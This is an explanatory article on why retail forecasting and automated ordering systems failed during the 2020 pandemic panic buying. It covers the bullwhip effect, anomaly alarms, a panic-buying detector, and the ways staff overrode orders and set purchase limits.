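Even the timid orders of case B turn out to be too large. The target of 396 after week 2 still has to cover only 180 sales. The system stops ordering for two weeks, and by week 6 the low sales have pulled the forecast down to 69. If demand then returns to 100, the ordinary stock runs out in week 8 and the shop has to dip into its reserve again. (In reality some of the customers who left without pasta in week 1 would have come back later, so demand would probably have fallen more slowly than in case A.)

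Retailers can correct for this, but each method has a drawback. Adulyasak and colleagues suggest estimating the missing demand from the rate of sales while stock lasted. If a shop sells all 150 packets by the middle of the week, the estimate for the full week is 300. But panic buyers come early, so the estimate may be too high. Fildes and colleagues advise retailers to exclude both the panic purchases before a stockout and the zeros after it, since neither helps predict future sales. In the pasta example, this would keep the forecast at 100 throughout. The shop would avoid most of the later surplus, but during the surge it would only replace what it had sold.

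### How the swing grows on the way to the factory

Suppose the warehouse supplying the shop in case A uses the same ordering rule and has only the shop's orders to forecast from. When those orders jump from 100 to 540 packets, its forecast rises to 276, and it orders 540 + 3 × 176 = 1,068 packets from the manufacturer. If the manufacturer buys its materials by the same rule, it then orders enough for about 2,230 packets. Customers tripled their purchases, but the manufacturer's order is 22 times its normal size. The warehouse orders another 646 packets the following week. Then the shop's orders stop, leaving the warehouse with about 1,030 packets in stock or on the way.

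This is the bullwhip effect. According to Chen and colleagues, executives at Procter & Gamble coined the name after noticing that orders for Pampers nappies fluctuated widely even though parents bought them at a fairly constant rate. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) gives the classic explanation, which has four causes: each firm updates its forecasts from its customers' orders, firms order in batches, prices change, and suppliers ration goods.

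Forecast updating is the only cause of the swings in the pasta example. Lee and colleagues prove that when high demand tends to follow high demand, this alone makes orders more variable than sales, and that the effect grows with the lead time. Even a buyer who keeps track of all the goods on order and minimises costs will amplify the swings. This result answered an earlier explanation, based on experiments in which players ran a small supply chain and seemed to forget about goods already on order. Long and colleagues have since found a bullwhip among language-model agents playing the same game. The proof doesn't show that the orders of 2020 were rational, because the buyer in the model knows the process that generates demand, and that process never changes.

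Giving suppliers the sales figures from the tills partly solves this problem. If the warehouse in the example forecast from pasta sales instead of shop orders, its first order would be 540 + 3 × 80 = 780 packets instead of 1,068. It would still have to replace the 540 packets the shop took, but its forecast would no longer count the shop's restocking as customer demand.

A shop that batches combines several weeks' needs into one large order, so its supplier receives nothing from it in the weeks between. In *A Critical Note on "Information Distortion in a Supply Chain"*, Ma and Huo (2025) dispute the 1997 proof that batching makes orders more variable than demand. For two shops that each order every second week, with an average weekly demand of 10 and a variance of 1, the 1997 formula makes orders 201 times as variable as demand, whereas field studies usually find single-digit ratios. Most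 of the gap arises because the formula counts weeks without orders as orders of zero, while Ma and Huo compare only the totals for whole cycles. They conclude that batching can even reduce this variability, but by their own formula this happens only if busy and quiet weeks tend to cancel out within a cycle.

Price changes cause swings in orders because buyers stockpile when the supplier's price is low and then order little or nothing until the next discount, regardless of how much customers are buying.

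Rationing was probably the most important additional cause in 2020. Suppose two shops each need 300 packets, and a supplier with only 400 divides them in proportion to orders. If both shops order 300, each gets 200. If one orders 600 instead, it gets 267 and the other gets 133, so both have a reason to inflate their orders. If both order 600, each still gets 200, but the supplier sees demand for 1,200 packets when the shops need only 600. Lee and colleagues suggest dividing scarce goods according to past sales instead, which removes the reward for inflating orders.

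For two decades this theory had no field evidence. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) then studied 73 stores of a Chinese supermarket chain from 2011 to 2014. When the warehouse's stock of a product was in its lowest tenth, the chance that a store would order it on a given day rose from 9.6% to 12.8%. These runs on the warehouse increased the bullwhip effect by 6% to 19%, depending on the measure. The warehouse filled orders in the sequence it received them, so stores gained nothing by exaggerating their orders and were instead hoarding goods they wanted.

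The software at that chain recommended an order for each product from ten variables, which didn't include the warehouse's stock. Staff could see that stock on their screens, and they changed about 10% of the recommendations, so people probably started the runs. An order-up-to rule like the one in the pasta example doesn't anticipate a shortage and so can't order extra because of one, but it will pass on the inflated orders of anyone who does.

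*Impact of COVID-19 on The Bullwhip Effect Across U.S. Industries* (Saricioglu, Erol Genevois and Cedolin, 2025) finds that the pandemic significantly amplified the bullwhip effect, with large differences between industries. Data for whole industries can't be used to tell how much of this came from software and how much from nervous buyers.

### Panic sales credited to a promotion

Many forecasting systems estimate how much a promotion adds to sales by comparing weeks with and without one. Suppose that four pasta promotions each raised sales by 30%, and that the shop ran a fifth promotion in the first week of the panic, when sales tripled. The average estimated effect is now (4 × 30% + 200%)/5 = 64%. If the shop sells 100 packs in an ordinary week, the system forecasts 164 sales for the next promotion instead of 130. This error can go unnoticed for months and distort forecasts long after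 the shelves are full again.

Fildes and colleagues saw enormous effects of this kind for promotions on staples such as olive oil early in the pandemic. They think hoarding caused these effects and that they are unlikely to recur. Adulyasak and colleagues describe a variant in which people shop less often but fill bigger baskets. A system that chooses promotions could attribute the bigger baskets to whatever was being promoted and recommend the same promotions again. The fault is well understood, but neither paper documents an order that went wrong because of it, so its size is unknown.

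Pasta sales alone can't show how much of the rise was due to the discount, because the discount and the panic buying happened in the same week. Sales of a similar product can help. If rice sales also tripled at full price, the discount on pasta probably had very little effect.

### When the goal no longer fitted

A system can forecast demand correctly and still order the wrong amount if someone set its goal for different circumstances. This can happen with the critical fractile, the share of periods in which the retailer aims to meet all demand. Toilet paper is bulky and earns little. If each pack sold earns 5 pence and each pack left over costs 10 pence, the fractile is 5/(5+10), or about 0.33, and the retailer profits most by running out in two periods out of three. If the retailer also counts 85 pence of lost goodwill for each customer who finds none, the fractile rises to 90/(90+10),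 or 0.9.

Amazon faced roughly this conflict. In *The case of the missing toilet paper*, Wieczner (2020) quotes a former Amazon executive who said that the company made little or no profit on toilet paper, even at pandemic volumes. Failing to sell it, however, hurt customer service. On 21 March, Amazon announced that it was temporarily keeping some other goods out of its warehouses to make room for household staples. No forecast could have produced that decision, because the decision changed what the stock was for.

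Fair access is harder still to express as a margin. A shop with 150 packets of pasta sells them all whether 50 customers take three each or 150 customers are limited to one, so maximising sales or profit does not favour the limit. The limit matters most to people who can't easily shop earlier or elsewhere. The IFS, a British economic research institute, published a comment on the panic buying that warned that people on lower incomes were less able to change their shopping habits and called for priority access for vulnerable shoppers.

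Better data could even have made things worse. Adulyasak and colleagues note that people were buying hand sanitiser at unprecedented prices, and that a pricing model trained on older data would have missed some of the possible revenue. A model with current data would have set higher prices. They don't address the ethics of this, but a more accurate system would clearly have been more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

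### What no forecast could have cured

Some shelves were empty because suppliers could not meet the surge in demand, not because of forecasting errors. Wieczner reports that toilet paper sales in the United States on 12 March were 734% higher than on the same day a year earlier. The supply chain held no more than two or three weeks' worth of toilet paper. Paper machines normally ran at 92% of capacity and reached 99.8% in March, but output rose by only 8%. An operator of a plant that turns large paper rolls into finished products told CBS News that most mills were already running around the clock and had no idle machines to start.

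Earlier warning would have helped little. Raising the mills' use of capacity from 92% to 99.8% adds about 8.5% to output, so two months at full production before the panic would have built up only about five extra days of supply. Procter & Gamble did raise production of toothpaste and moisturiser in February, but it never got ahead of demand for paper products. A paper machine costs roughly $300 million, compared with under $10 million for a new detergent-bottling line.

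Flour was scarce for a different physical reason, a limit on how many small bags millers could pack. In Fab Flour's *Availability of flour in shops*, Alex Waugh, head of the British millers' trade association, says the UK had plenty of flour and was producing about 90,000 tonnes a week, but only around 4% normally went through shops. The rest went to bakeries and food manufacturers in tankers or large bags. Millers ran their small-bag packing lines at full capacity and raised output from 2 million bags a week to as many as 4 million, but that was only enough for about 15% of households to buy a bag each week. The Conversation's *Why flour is still missing from supermarket shelves* describes the same bottleneck in Australia, where retail sales of flour rose by 140% in March.

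If a retailer ordered less of a product than customers wanted, the fault lay in the forecast or the ordering rule. If the supplier delivered less than the retailer ordered, supply was short. For example, if the pasta supplier can ship only 200 packets a week, the orders of 540 in case A and 210 in case B both bring 200 packets at first, and a perfect forecast would have brought no more. By May, toilet paper manufacturers were sending retailers only a fraction of their orders.

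Physical limits probably explain most of the long shortages of toilet paper and flour. Forecasting and ordering errors better explain why systems ordered too little of goods that suppliers could still provide, and why large orders arrived after demand had gone. How much each cause contributed across a whole supermarket is unknown.

The two problems also make each other worse. A physical shortage empties the shelf, so recorded sales understate demand and the next forecast falls. It can also cause a surplus later, when delayed orders arrive after nobody needs them. Wieczner describes an Amazon customer in San Francisco whose regular toilet paper delivery failed to arrive four times in a row, starting in late February. At the end of April, after he had bought some in a shop, three 24-roll packs arrived within a week.

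Anderson argued in UT Austin News that purchase limits would stabilize the whole supply chain, because shoppers who see full shelves stop hoarding. He applied this only to goods whose production hadn't shrunk and thought limits useless in a real production shortage. Limits can't increase the total supply in such a shortage, but they still affect who gets a share. For flour, Waugh suggested that shops stock larger bags for regular home bakers, which would have bypassed the packing lines. An ordering system can't generate this option, because it only sets quantities for products already on its list.

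## How was the breakdown noticed?

The earliest warnings came from people who had heard about the outbreak in China, weeks before domestic sales changed. Staff noticed next, when they saw empty shelves. Measures of what customers received took longer to show the problem, and periodic reports on forecast errors took longer still. Complaints came last, after customers had already gone without products. No retailer compared how quickly these routes revealed the problem, so the order is inferred from comparing different companies and from how each route works.

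### News from abroad and empty shelves

H-E-B, a supermarket chain with roughly 400 stores in Texas and Mexico, is the clearest case of a retailer acting on news. Its managers gave interviews for *Inside the Story of How H-E-B Planned for the Pandemic* (Solomon and Forbes, 2020). Justen Noakes, the company's director of emergency preparedness, said that H-E-B started watching the virus in "probably the second week in January", when reports arrived through its global sourcing business. The company had drawn up a pandemic plan in 2005 because of bird flu and had used it during the 2009 swine flu outbreak. On 2 February 2020, ten days before the first case in Texas, staff compared this plan with events in China. They also worked through how they would handle an outbreak in Houston. Chinese retailers sent them information on how shopping had changed as the virus spread. H-E-B opened its emergency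 operations centre on 4 March and began limiting purchases of some products at about the same time.

The news gave H-E-B time to prepare but didn't show which products would run out. Shoppers went for masks first, then cleaning supplies and disinfectant. "I don't think anybody saw the toilet paper rush coming," Noakes said, and H-E-B's president still found it hard to understand. An ordering system needs a quantity for each product, and the reports from Wuhan didn't include one for toilet paper. According to Grocery Dive, the preparations helped H-E-B introduce social distancing before other chains, but its shelves emptied like everyone else's.

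This account comes from H-E-B's own managers, who were looking back on a success. McCombs School of Business' *Helping Texans Thrive* gives the same sequence, from first discussions in January to the tabletop exercise, but it is also an interview with the company. The exact dates in February and March are probably more reliable than the January timing, which is qualified with "probably".

Some companies tried to feed outside data into their models. One director told MIT Sloan Management Review that a data team could be judged by how quickly it brought in outside figures, such as Johns Hopkins University's COVID-19 counts. Ford's analysts tracked car journeys, air pollution and car-related internet searches, though their director, Craig Brabec, conceded that some of these might only move in parallel with car sales. Google searches had a similar limitation. Adulyasak and colleagues show that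 searches for toilet paper, hand sanitiser and flour spiked during the panic buying of March 2020. Because these searches rose along with sales, they could help confirm the panic but gave little advance warning of it.

Governments know when they will announce a lockdown, so they could give retailers better warning. In *Consumer panic in the COVID-19 pandemic*, from the Australian research centre CEPAR, the researcher Neal suggests that governments tell supermarkets beforehand. Supermarkets could then move toilet paper from warehouses to the shop floor, or announce purchase limits at the same time as the lockdown. This would let them plan for part of the panic much as they would for a peak with a known date.

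Without such a warning, staff could still see the shelves. Michael Leas, a stock controller at a nine-aisle H-E-B store in the town of Edna, described coming to work to find the paper aisle empty and the water and bread gone. An employee who sees this knows immediately that customers wanted more than they got, which can't be learned from the sales record.

### Metrics, error reports and complaints

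Vanian reported that Instacart's engineers noticed their model was in trouble when the share of ordered items that shoppers found fell sharply. This share is an outcome metric, meaning it measures what customers received. Unlike a sales total, it gets visibly worse when a shelf is empty, because each missing item counts as a failure. But it drops only after some customers have gone without items they ordered.

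Error reports add another delay, because somebody has to compare forecasts with sales after the sales are in. At Hanesbrands, which had over 100,000 forecasting models, Lydia Hassell shortened this delay by running her exception reports weekly, "or even more frequently", instead of monthly. She told MIT Sloan Management Review that she immediately began using the reports to update and test models for forecasting into 2021.

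With monthly reports, a change goes unseen for about two weeks on average and a month at worst. The two-week pasta panic in the worked example could begin and end between two reports. With weekly reports, the longest wait is seven days. Hanesbrands also had an advantage over a seller of toilet paper because demand for clothing fell. Sales records show a fall in full as long as the shops are open, but they show a surge only until the stock runs out. The interview includes no count of what the extra reports caught, so the benefit of more frequent reports is plausible but unmeasured.

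Complaints take longest to arrive, since a customer has to fail to get something and then tell somebody. Many customers complained in March 2020. Shop clerks faced angry and frightened customers, as Hansen describes in *How AI Can Tame Pandemic Panic Buying*, and people vented about missing products on social media. By then, retailers mostly knew already. Warut Khern-am-nuai, an information systems researcher at McGill University, told Hansen that most of the retailers his team spoke to knew about the situation but did too little, too late. If he is right, many retailers lost more time between noticing the problem and acting on it than before they noticed it.

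### Automatic alarms

Software can watch for forecast errors continuously. The managers interviewed by MIT Sloan Management Review planned to audit their models more often, and the article recommends borrowing control limits from factory quality control for this. Ordering software has had a similar check for decades, the tracking signal:

tracking signal = sum of forecast errors / mean absolute error

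The top line of the ratio adds the errors with their signs, so forecasts that are too high cancel out forecasts that are too low. The sum should stay fairly close to zero if the process hasn't changed, but it keeps growing if the forecast is too low week after week. According to SAP's *Monitoring the Selected Forecast Model*, the company's software calculates this ratio with every forecast to catch changes in a product's consumption in time to react.

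The alarm can fail because the formula divides by the average error, which the panic also raises. Suppose the pasta forecast was off by 16 packets in an average week before the panic. In week 1 of case A, where the shop can serve every customer, the error is 200 packets. Dividing that by the old average gives a signal of 12.5. But if the software first updates the average with a smoothing weight of 0.4, the average rises to about 90 and the signal is only 2.2. A week later it reaches 3.1. With an alarm limit of 4, the system would not raise an alarm in either week, even though demand had tripled.

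A CUSUM alarm, short for "cumulative sum", avoids this by measuring against a fixed baseline. iTeh's *Control charts*, a summary of an international standard, describes the principle as subtracting a target value from each observation and adding up the differences. For the pasta shop, take a baseline of 100 packets a week and a standard deviation of 20. The upward total is then:

new total = old total + (sales − 100)/20 − 0.5, or zero if the result is negative

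The alarm goes off when the total passes 5. Subtracting the allowance of 0.5 removes ordinary noise, so that only a persistent excess accumulates. The statistics software company SigmaXL explains that an allowance of 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation, here 20 packets. A matching total uses (100 − sales)/20 to detect falls in sales.

In case B, the shop can put only 150 packets on the shelf each panic week. The table shows the alarm applied to both cases, without restarting the totals after an alarm.

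| Week | A: recorded sales | A: upward total | B: recorded sales | B: upward total | A and B: downward total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 9.5 | 150 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 300 | 19.0 | 150 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 16.5 | 60 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 60 | 14.0 | 60 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 60 | 11.5 | 60 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 60 | 9.0 | 60 | 0 | 6.0 |

In case A the alarm goes off in the first week of the panic, when the total reaches (300 − 100)/20 − 0.5 = 9.5. In case B the total is 2.0 after the first week and 4.0 after the second, so the alarm doesn't go off in either week. The stockout prevented the alarm from detecting the change, just as it prevented the forecast from reflecting it.

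In case B, the downward total triggers the first alarm in week 6, a month after the panic ended. The alarm signals weak demand, but households have nearly finished their stored pasta and may soon be buying normally again, so a manager who trusted it would cut orders at a bad time.

A smaller stock makes the problem worse. If the shop could sell only 110 packets a week, each week would add 0.5 to the total and the allowance would take 0.5 away, so the alarm would never go off, however many customers left with nothing. The shop could instead run the alarm on demand estimated from the rate of sales before the stockout. An estimate of 300 would raise the total to 9.5, as in case A. The shop could also count how often shelves are empty, which is roughly what Leas did when he walked down the paper aisle.

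### Earlier alarms mean more false ones

Lowering the threshold would also catch the panic in case B, but it would cause more false alarms. Designers of these alarms use the average run length, which is the average number of observations before an alarm. SAS, another statistics software company, says this should be long while nothing has changed and short once something has. These aims conflict because a lower threshold shortens the average run length in both cases.

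If weekly sales are independent and follow a bell curve, a standard approximation gives about 940 weeks between false upward alarms at a threshold of 5. That is 18 years for one product, but a company watching 100,000 products would get about 100 false alarms every week. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 would catch case B in its second week and shorten the average delay in spotting a lasting rise of 20 packets from about ten weeks to about seven, but the company would have to investigate around 500 false alarms a week.

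SigmaXL passes on advice to use a larger allowance, such as 0.9, to avoid false alarms. In case B, this would reduce the two readings to 1.6 and 3.2, making the hidden panic buying even harder to spot. Almost any setting can detect a jump of ten standard deviations, but the choice matters for small shifts and for large ones that a stockout makes look small.

*Dominant tracking signals* (1988), a study of alarms for exponentially smoothed forecasts, found that the limits then in use could produce false-alarm rates substantially different from the stated ones. It also found that a signal based on smoothed errors, in which old errors gradually lose weight, worked substantially better than a plain running sum. Shop sales are often more irregular than a bell curve implies, so the real number of false alarms is probably higher than 100 a week.

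The location of alarms can help a retailer distinguish panic buying from false alarms. False alarms are normally scattered across the product range, while panic buying sets off many alarms at once in related products and neighbouring stores. A retailer can't detect this pattern by monitoring each product in isolation.

### A detector built for panic buying

In their review, Adulyasak and colleagues recommend a detector that monitors many sales figures together. It comes from the 42-store study of panic buying, *Using AI to detect panic buying and improve products distribution amid pandemic* (2023). Three of the review's four authors also worked on that study, so their recommendation isn't independent.

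The detector uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each observation into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. The few numbers can't hold every detail, so the network has to learn the regularities in the data. It rebuilds ordinary observations well and unusual ones badly, and a badly rebuilt observation gets a high anomaly score. ("Variational" means that the network uses a probability distribution over those few numbers instead of fixed values. The score can also take into account how far this distribution is from a standard one.)

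Suppose a shop usually sells two jars of sauce for every three packets of pasta. An hour with 30 packets and 2 jars, rather than the expected 20, breaks that pattern. Separate alarms for pasta and sauce would miss it if both numbers were within their usual ranges.

*Variational autoencoders for anomaly detection in choice modelling datasets* (Muñoz, Hess and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on artificial data about people's choices, with anomalies planted in it. Checking one variable at a time found 20% of the anomalies. A basic autoencoder found 30%, about the same as the 29% found using the Mahalanobis distance, a much older measure of how unusual a combination of values is. The autoencoder did clearly better only in a version with mixed effects, a standard way to allow for consistent differences between groups of observations, and that version still found less than half of the anomalies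 (48%). These were not shop sales, so the percentages don't carry over to panic buying, but they are a reason to compare any such detector with simpler methods.

The panic-buying study used more than 15 million sales records. According to Hansen, it covered 398 toilet paper products, 255 canned soups and 554 household cleaners. The researchers added Twitter and Google Trends data on "COVID-19" and the three product categories, as well as articles from three local news outlets.

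The detector first looks for statistical anomalies in the chain's own sales, without needing anyone to label past panics. It then sorts them into "pertinent" and "non-pertinent" anomalies. A spike during a fire sale is non-pertinent because the shop expects it. A spike is pertinent if it spreads to other stores, causes an unexpected stockout or leads to further anomalies. One burst of toilet paper sales within five minutes may mean nothing, but several in a row are suspicious. Retailers can define "pertinent" themselves and grade the severity of each case.

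The second stage is necessary because the detector can raise an alarm within five minutes. A chain that checked each of those 1,207 products separately in 42 stores, every five minutes for twelve hours, would make about 7.3 million checks a day. If one check in a thousand gave a false alarm, staff would face about 7,300 false alarms a day. Adulyasak and colleagues suggest watching a few products and stores where demand tends to shift first, partly to save money. For example, urban stores are likely to see panic buying before rural ones, and masks would have been a good product to watch at H-E-B.

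Hansen reports that the detector was 60% accurate without the outside data and 85% accurate with it. The improvement fits the idea that you can't tell from sales alone why people are buying. But accuracy combines missed panics and false alarms in one figure, and Hansen gives neither rate. If 85 of every 100 spikes were harmless promotions, a detector that dismissed every spike would also be 85% accurate and would never find a panic. The researchers also chose their products and search terms knowing what had happened. Nobody could have searched for "COVID-19" in January 2020, because the disease didn't get that name until February.

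The study's 57% improvement in access is the simulated effect of limiting customers to one item of toilet paper each from 12 to 19 March. A shop would have got the same benefit if a manager rather than a neural network had prompted the limit, and H-E-B was already limiting some purchases in early March. By 12 March, American toilet paper sales had risen so much that even a crude alarm could have caught the surge if the shelves weren't yet empty.

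In Delve's *New Normal*, a podcast from McGill's business school, Khern-am-nuai said that the chain had since used the tool in its stores and that there had been no panic buying after the first wave. He wouldn't say for certain that the tool was the reason. However, his own review with Adulyasak and colleagues mentions another wave of panic buying in November 2020. Neither account is enough to tell whether the tool works, because that would require a comparison with similar stores that lacked it.

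### Noticing a surge without knowing its cause

Khern-am-nuai's team aimed only to detect panic buying once it had begun, because it had happened too rarely for a model to learn to predict it. Detection is easier than prediction, but it doesn't show what caused the anomaly. A half-price offer that tripled pasta sales would have produced the same CUSUM total of 9.5. The team used social media to rule out such explanations, since people complain online about hoarding and empty shelves but not usually about a discount.

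Rumours are a weakness of this approach. Khern-am-nuai's team found no evidence of misinformation in its data, but he accepted that misinformation could mislead the detector and, if systematic, would also affect Google Trends. A false rumour of a shortage is a difficult case because it can still empty the shelves. To forecast demand, a retailer needs to know whether shoppers believe the rumour, even if it is false.

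Software at the British online supermarket Ocado mistook a surge in demand for a cyberattack. "Our systems thought that they were suffering a denial of service attack," its finance director, Duncan Tatton-Brown, said in Business Standard's *Virus-linked sales soar at UK online supermarket Ocado* (2020). Such an attack floods a website with traffic to bring it down, and The London Economic pointed out that thousands of real people visiting at once can have the same effect. Tatton-Brown said demand had reached four times the previous record.

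Kahn (2020), in *These robot-powered warehouses could save grocers*, also reports that the traffic triggered Ocado's cybersecurity systems. Kahn says visits to the website rose to 100 times their normal level, while Tatton-Brown said transactions did. If "transactions" means completed orders, Kahn's version is more plausible, because Ocado's UK grocery sales in March were only a little over 20% higher than a year earlier. Delivery slots were booked up for a week, so most of the extra visitors could not have bought anything. The traffic therefore revealed demand that was missing from the sales record, but it overstated that demand, since the same people probably kept coming back to look for a slot.

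In both accounts, it was Ocado's security software that mistook customers for hackers. Neither account mentions employees who believed the software or customers it blocked. The software correctly identified the traffic as abnormal but misidentified the cause. Such an error matters most when software acts on its own diagnosis. For example, a defence that shuts out suspicious traffic would turn away shoppers, and an ordering system that treated a real attack as demand would buy goods for customers who didn't exist.

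Ocado's managers knew that customers were stockpiling. Much of the increase in demand was for dry goods and other products that keep, so the company expected demand for many of these to fall below normal in the second half of the year, as customers used up what they had stored. It left its full-year sales forecast unchanged.

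## What did people override, and how?

Once staff knew that demand had changed, they could correct the sales data, replace the forecasting model, change the orders, limit what customers bought, or change the goal the system was working towards. A correction early in this sequence carries through to every later step, whereas someone who corrects an order may have to do it again the next day.

In late April 2020, WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, and the software company Blue Yonder surveyed 105 senior executives in retail supply chains in Europe, Asia and the Americas. The university's *New study provides insights into how retailers have responded to COVID-19* (2020) reports that 58% said swings in demand and supply had required a high degree of manual intervention. This gives only a rough idea of how common such intervention was, because the executives gave impressions rather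 than counts of changed orders, and "a high degree" could mean very different things at different companies. Blue Yonder sells planning and ordering software, and one of its vice presidents concluded from the results that retailers should invest in automation. The study also found that supply chain systems had been effective. Both findings could be true, since a system can work well because people keep correcting it.

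### The sales data

Researchers interviewed managers at six leading German grocery retailers in up to three rounds between August 2020 and March 2022. The retailers' automatic store ordering systems recorded the panic sales but mostly failed to identify them as one-off events, so later forecasts were too high. Most of the retailers edited the sales history by hand.

One hypermarket chain tried to remove the panic purchases and keep the seasonal pattern, but its software couldn't do this. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 packets of pasta a week, Easter usually adds 20, and panic buying pushes Easter-week sales to 300. Deleting the week would also remove the Easter effect. Staff could keep that effect by replacing 300 with 120, but somebody has to judge that 120 is right. Fildes and colleagues advise marking the zeros from closed shops as invalid, which is the same kind of correction for sales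 that were too low.

A single edit of this kind corrects the forecast, the target and the order together. But it only removes a misleading number. During the panic, the shop still needed an estimate of next week's demand, which it couldn't get by cleaning old data.

### The forecasting model

The companies that put machine learning on hold got their estimates from moving averages or from asking "What did we ship yesterday?" A manager at a global consumer goods company told MIT Sloan Management Review that the team had stopped worrying about detailed forecasts and was "just trying to get the shapes of the distributions right". These methods need only a few days of data, and anyone can check the result.

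But these methods are risky if an automatic ordering rule acts on them. Using last week's sales as the forecast is the same as exponential smoothing with a weight of 1. In case A of the pasta example, where the shop can serve every customer, the target after the first panic week would have been 900 packets, and the shop would have ordered 900 instead of 540. By the end of week 3 it would have had 840 packets in stock or on order, when three weeks of sales at the new rate came to 180. Yesterday's shipments are also censored, because a warehouse can't ship what it has run out of. The managers in the interviews watched the demand data closely while using these methods, which was probably as important as the methods themselves.

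The consumer goods company turned to its hurricane models only after its data team understood the pandemic better. Those models presumably draw on earlier rushes on household staples, so they can provide numbers that ordinary sales history can't. The match is imperfect because, as Smith points out in *Revisiting AI's role in retail*, people evacuate for a hurricane but stay at home in a pandemic.

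Smith's article also reports a claim by Nikki Baird, a vice president at the retail software firm Aptos, that some companies "had to turn forecasting AI off" because it couldn't cope with such a complete change in shopping. Baird didn't name the companies. Her claim would be weak evidence on its own, but it fits the MIT Sloan Management Review interviews, and most of the German retailers froze the forecasting part of their store ordering systems (which weren't necessarily AI). A manager at one German chain gave a different reason for switching the ordering system off in some cases, which was that store managers were overreacting and would have used it to order 20 pallets of noodles.

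Some banks were more cautious and kept the model but tightened the rule for acting on its output. JPMorgan Chase raised its minimum credit score for new and refinanced mortgages to 700 and its minimum down payment to 20%. An analytics executive described modelling customers as before the pandemic and adding "an extra risk factor". Tightening the rule requires no new forecast, but it turns away some customers who would have repaid.

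### The orders

Overrides of orders tended to cause more overrides. Jim Hull, a strategy director at Blue Yonder, described to Logistics Management how store managers who noticed a product selling unusually fast placed special orders for more. When many stores did this, the distribution centre quickly ran out. Its planner then had to override the normal order to the supplier, sometimes by raising the quantities on purchase orders that were still open.

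In Germany, head offices took over decisions about order quantities from the stores. Store managers normally had wide powers to change the quantities the system proposed, and the software at the largest of the six retailers had no sensible upper limit on what they could order. When that retailer's head office began setting order quantities, some of the independent shopkeepers who run its stores ignored them and ordered full truckloads of toilet paper. Most of the retailers stopped filling store orders on a first-come, first-served basis. The hypermarket chain began sending each store a share of critical products without waiting for orders.

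The head offices divided scarce goods in different ways. Suppose a warehouse has 350 packets for two stores that each sell 100 a day, and one store has 50 left while the other has 400. A discount chain based its allocation partly on each store's sales in a reference period, which here would give both stores 175. Lee and colleagues had recommended using past sales like this. The largest retailer instead tried to make stocks last equally long everywhere. It would send all 350 packets to the first store, so that both stores had 400, enough for four days. The retailer's method does more to prevent empty shelves, but it requires accurate stock counts, and several of the German retailers couldn't analyse store inventories in real time.

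Changing an order also doesn't help for long if the forecast behind it stays the same. In case A, the shop orders 444 packets at the end of week 2, for delivery at the start of week 5. By the end of week 3 staff know that weekly sales have fallen to 60, so they have a week to cancel. Cancelling leaves the shop with 180 packets in stock or on order, three weeks' worth at the new rate. But the system's target is still 482, so that night it would order another 302. To prevent this, someone also has to correct the forecast or switch off automatic ordering for pasta.

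### What customers could buy

All six German retailers limited sales of goods that people were hoarding, such as flour, yeast and toilet paper. A drugstore chain limited each household to two disinfectants and moved them behind the counter because theft had risen sharply.

A retailer can choose the limit by simulation. Adulyasak and colleagues describe a "what-if" tool that estimates how long a store's stock will last, compares this with the delivery calendar to find the products most at risk, and then tries out different limits. Suppose a shop has 300 packs of toilet paper and the next truck comes in two days. Each day 150 customers want some. Going by past receipts, 75 of them will take one pack, 45 will take two and 30 will take four. The shop can then work out what happens under each limit:

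| Limit per customer | Packs wanted per day | Stock lasts | Customers served in two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 285 | 1.05 days | 158 |
| Two | 225 | 1.33 days | 200 |
| One | 150 | 2 days | 300 |

Only a limit of one pack makes the stock last until the truck arrives. If nobody gets around it, the shop serves 90% more customers than it would with no limit. But if the 75 customers a day who want more than one pack all come back for a second, the shop sells 225 packs a day and serves only 200 different customers, no more than with a limit of two. Warut Khern-am-nuai told Delve that limits work better online, since a physical shop can hardly track customers who don't use a membership card.

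The best-known result of this kind is the 57% improvement in access that Adulyasak, Benomar and colleagues simulated for a Canadian grocery chain with a limit of one toilet paper item per customer. Only the sales records behind this figure are real. Hansen reports it as the share of extra customers the chain could have served, which is an estimate because tills don't record people who leave with nothing. At least one retelling presents the simulated improvement as something that happened. *The power of artificial intelligence for managing pandemics*, a review for public health professionals, describes what appears to be the same study and reports that the researchers "were able to adjust distribution" and increase access substantially.

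The 57% increase also suggests that most customers weren't buying huge amounts. If the same stock sells out with or without the limit, serving 57% more people at one item each means customers had been taking about 1.57 items on average.

British data support the same conclusion. Economics Observatory's *Does rationing essential goods help to prevent panic buying and shortages?* looks at the 30 product categories with the largest increases in the four weeks before the UK lockdown. On average, households bought 44% more than a year earlier, and about 70% of the rise came from more frequent purchases rather than larger ones. A two-pack limit throughout the four weeks would have reduced the increase only to 34%, even if nobody had shopped more often in response. The actual limits came in the last few days before lockdown, when demand was already returning to normal.

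The two results are compatible because the Canadian simulation counts how many people share a scarce product under a stricter limit in the worst week, while the British calculation measures how much of the surge a looser limit would have prevented. Purchase limits seem much better at spreading stock among shoppers than at stopping panic buying.

Researchers disagree about when limits are worth having. Anderson thought them useless in a real production shortage, but in a model described in the World Economic Forum's *How to prevent shortages of critical supplies during a pandemic* (2023), they can help when capacity is seriously short and production is cheap, which might be the case early in a pandemic. Limits often make shortages worse in the model, though, because lower sales discourage suppliers from producing. The disagreement is partly about timing, since Anderson was concerned with calming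 shoppers and the model concerns how manufacturers respond.

*Consumer Welfare and Misallocation in Panic Buying of Gasoline* (Hofmann and Reinmuth, 2025), a study of a British petrol panic in September 2021, suggests that the right rule also depends on whether the fear is justified. It simulates a rule that lets drivers refuel only if their tank is less than half full. The rule works well if drivers are too pessimistic about the next delivery, because it keeps people who are topping up early from crowding out those with emptier tanks. But it does harm if the next delivery really is unlikely to come, because it turns away people with half a tank who depend heavily on their cars. A supermarket has even less information, since it can't check how much pasta customers have at home.

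### What the system was for

Amazon changed the objective when it restricted what could enter its warehouses. Its list of pandemic updates dates the notice to sellers to 17 March, four days before the 21 March announcement mentioned earlier. In *Temporarily prioritizing products coming into our fulfillment centers* (2020), Amazon said that household staples and medical supplies were running out and that it would prioritize these and other high-demand products. For all other products, it had "temporarily disabled shipment creation" until 5 April, so sellers couldn't book new deliveries. Amazon still accepted shipments created before 17 March, and it treated the vendors it bought from directly in a similar way.

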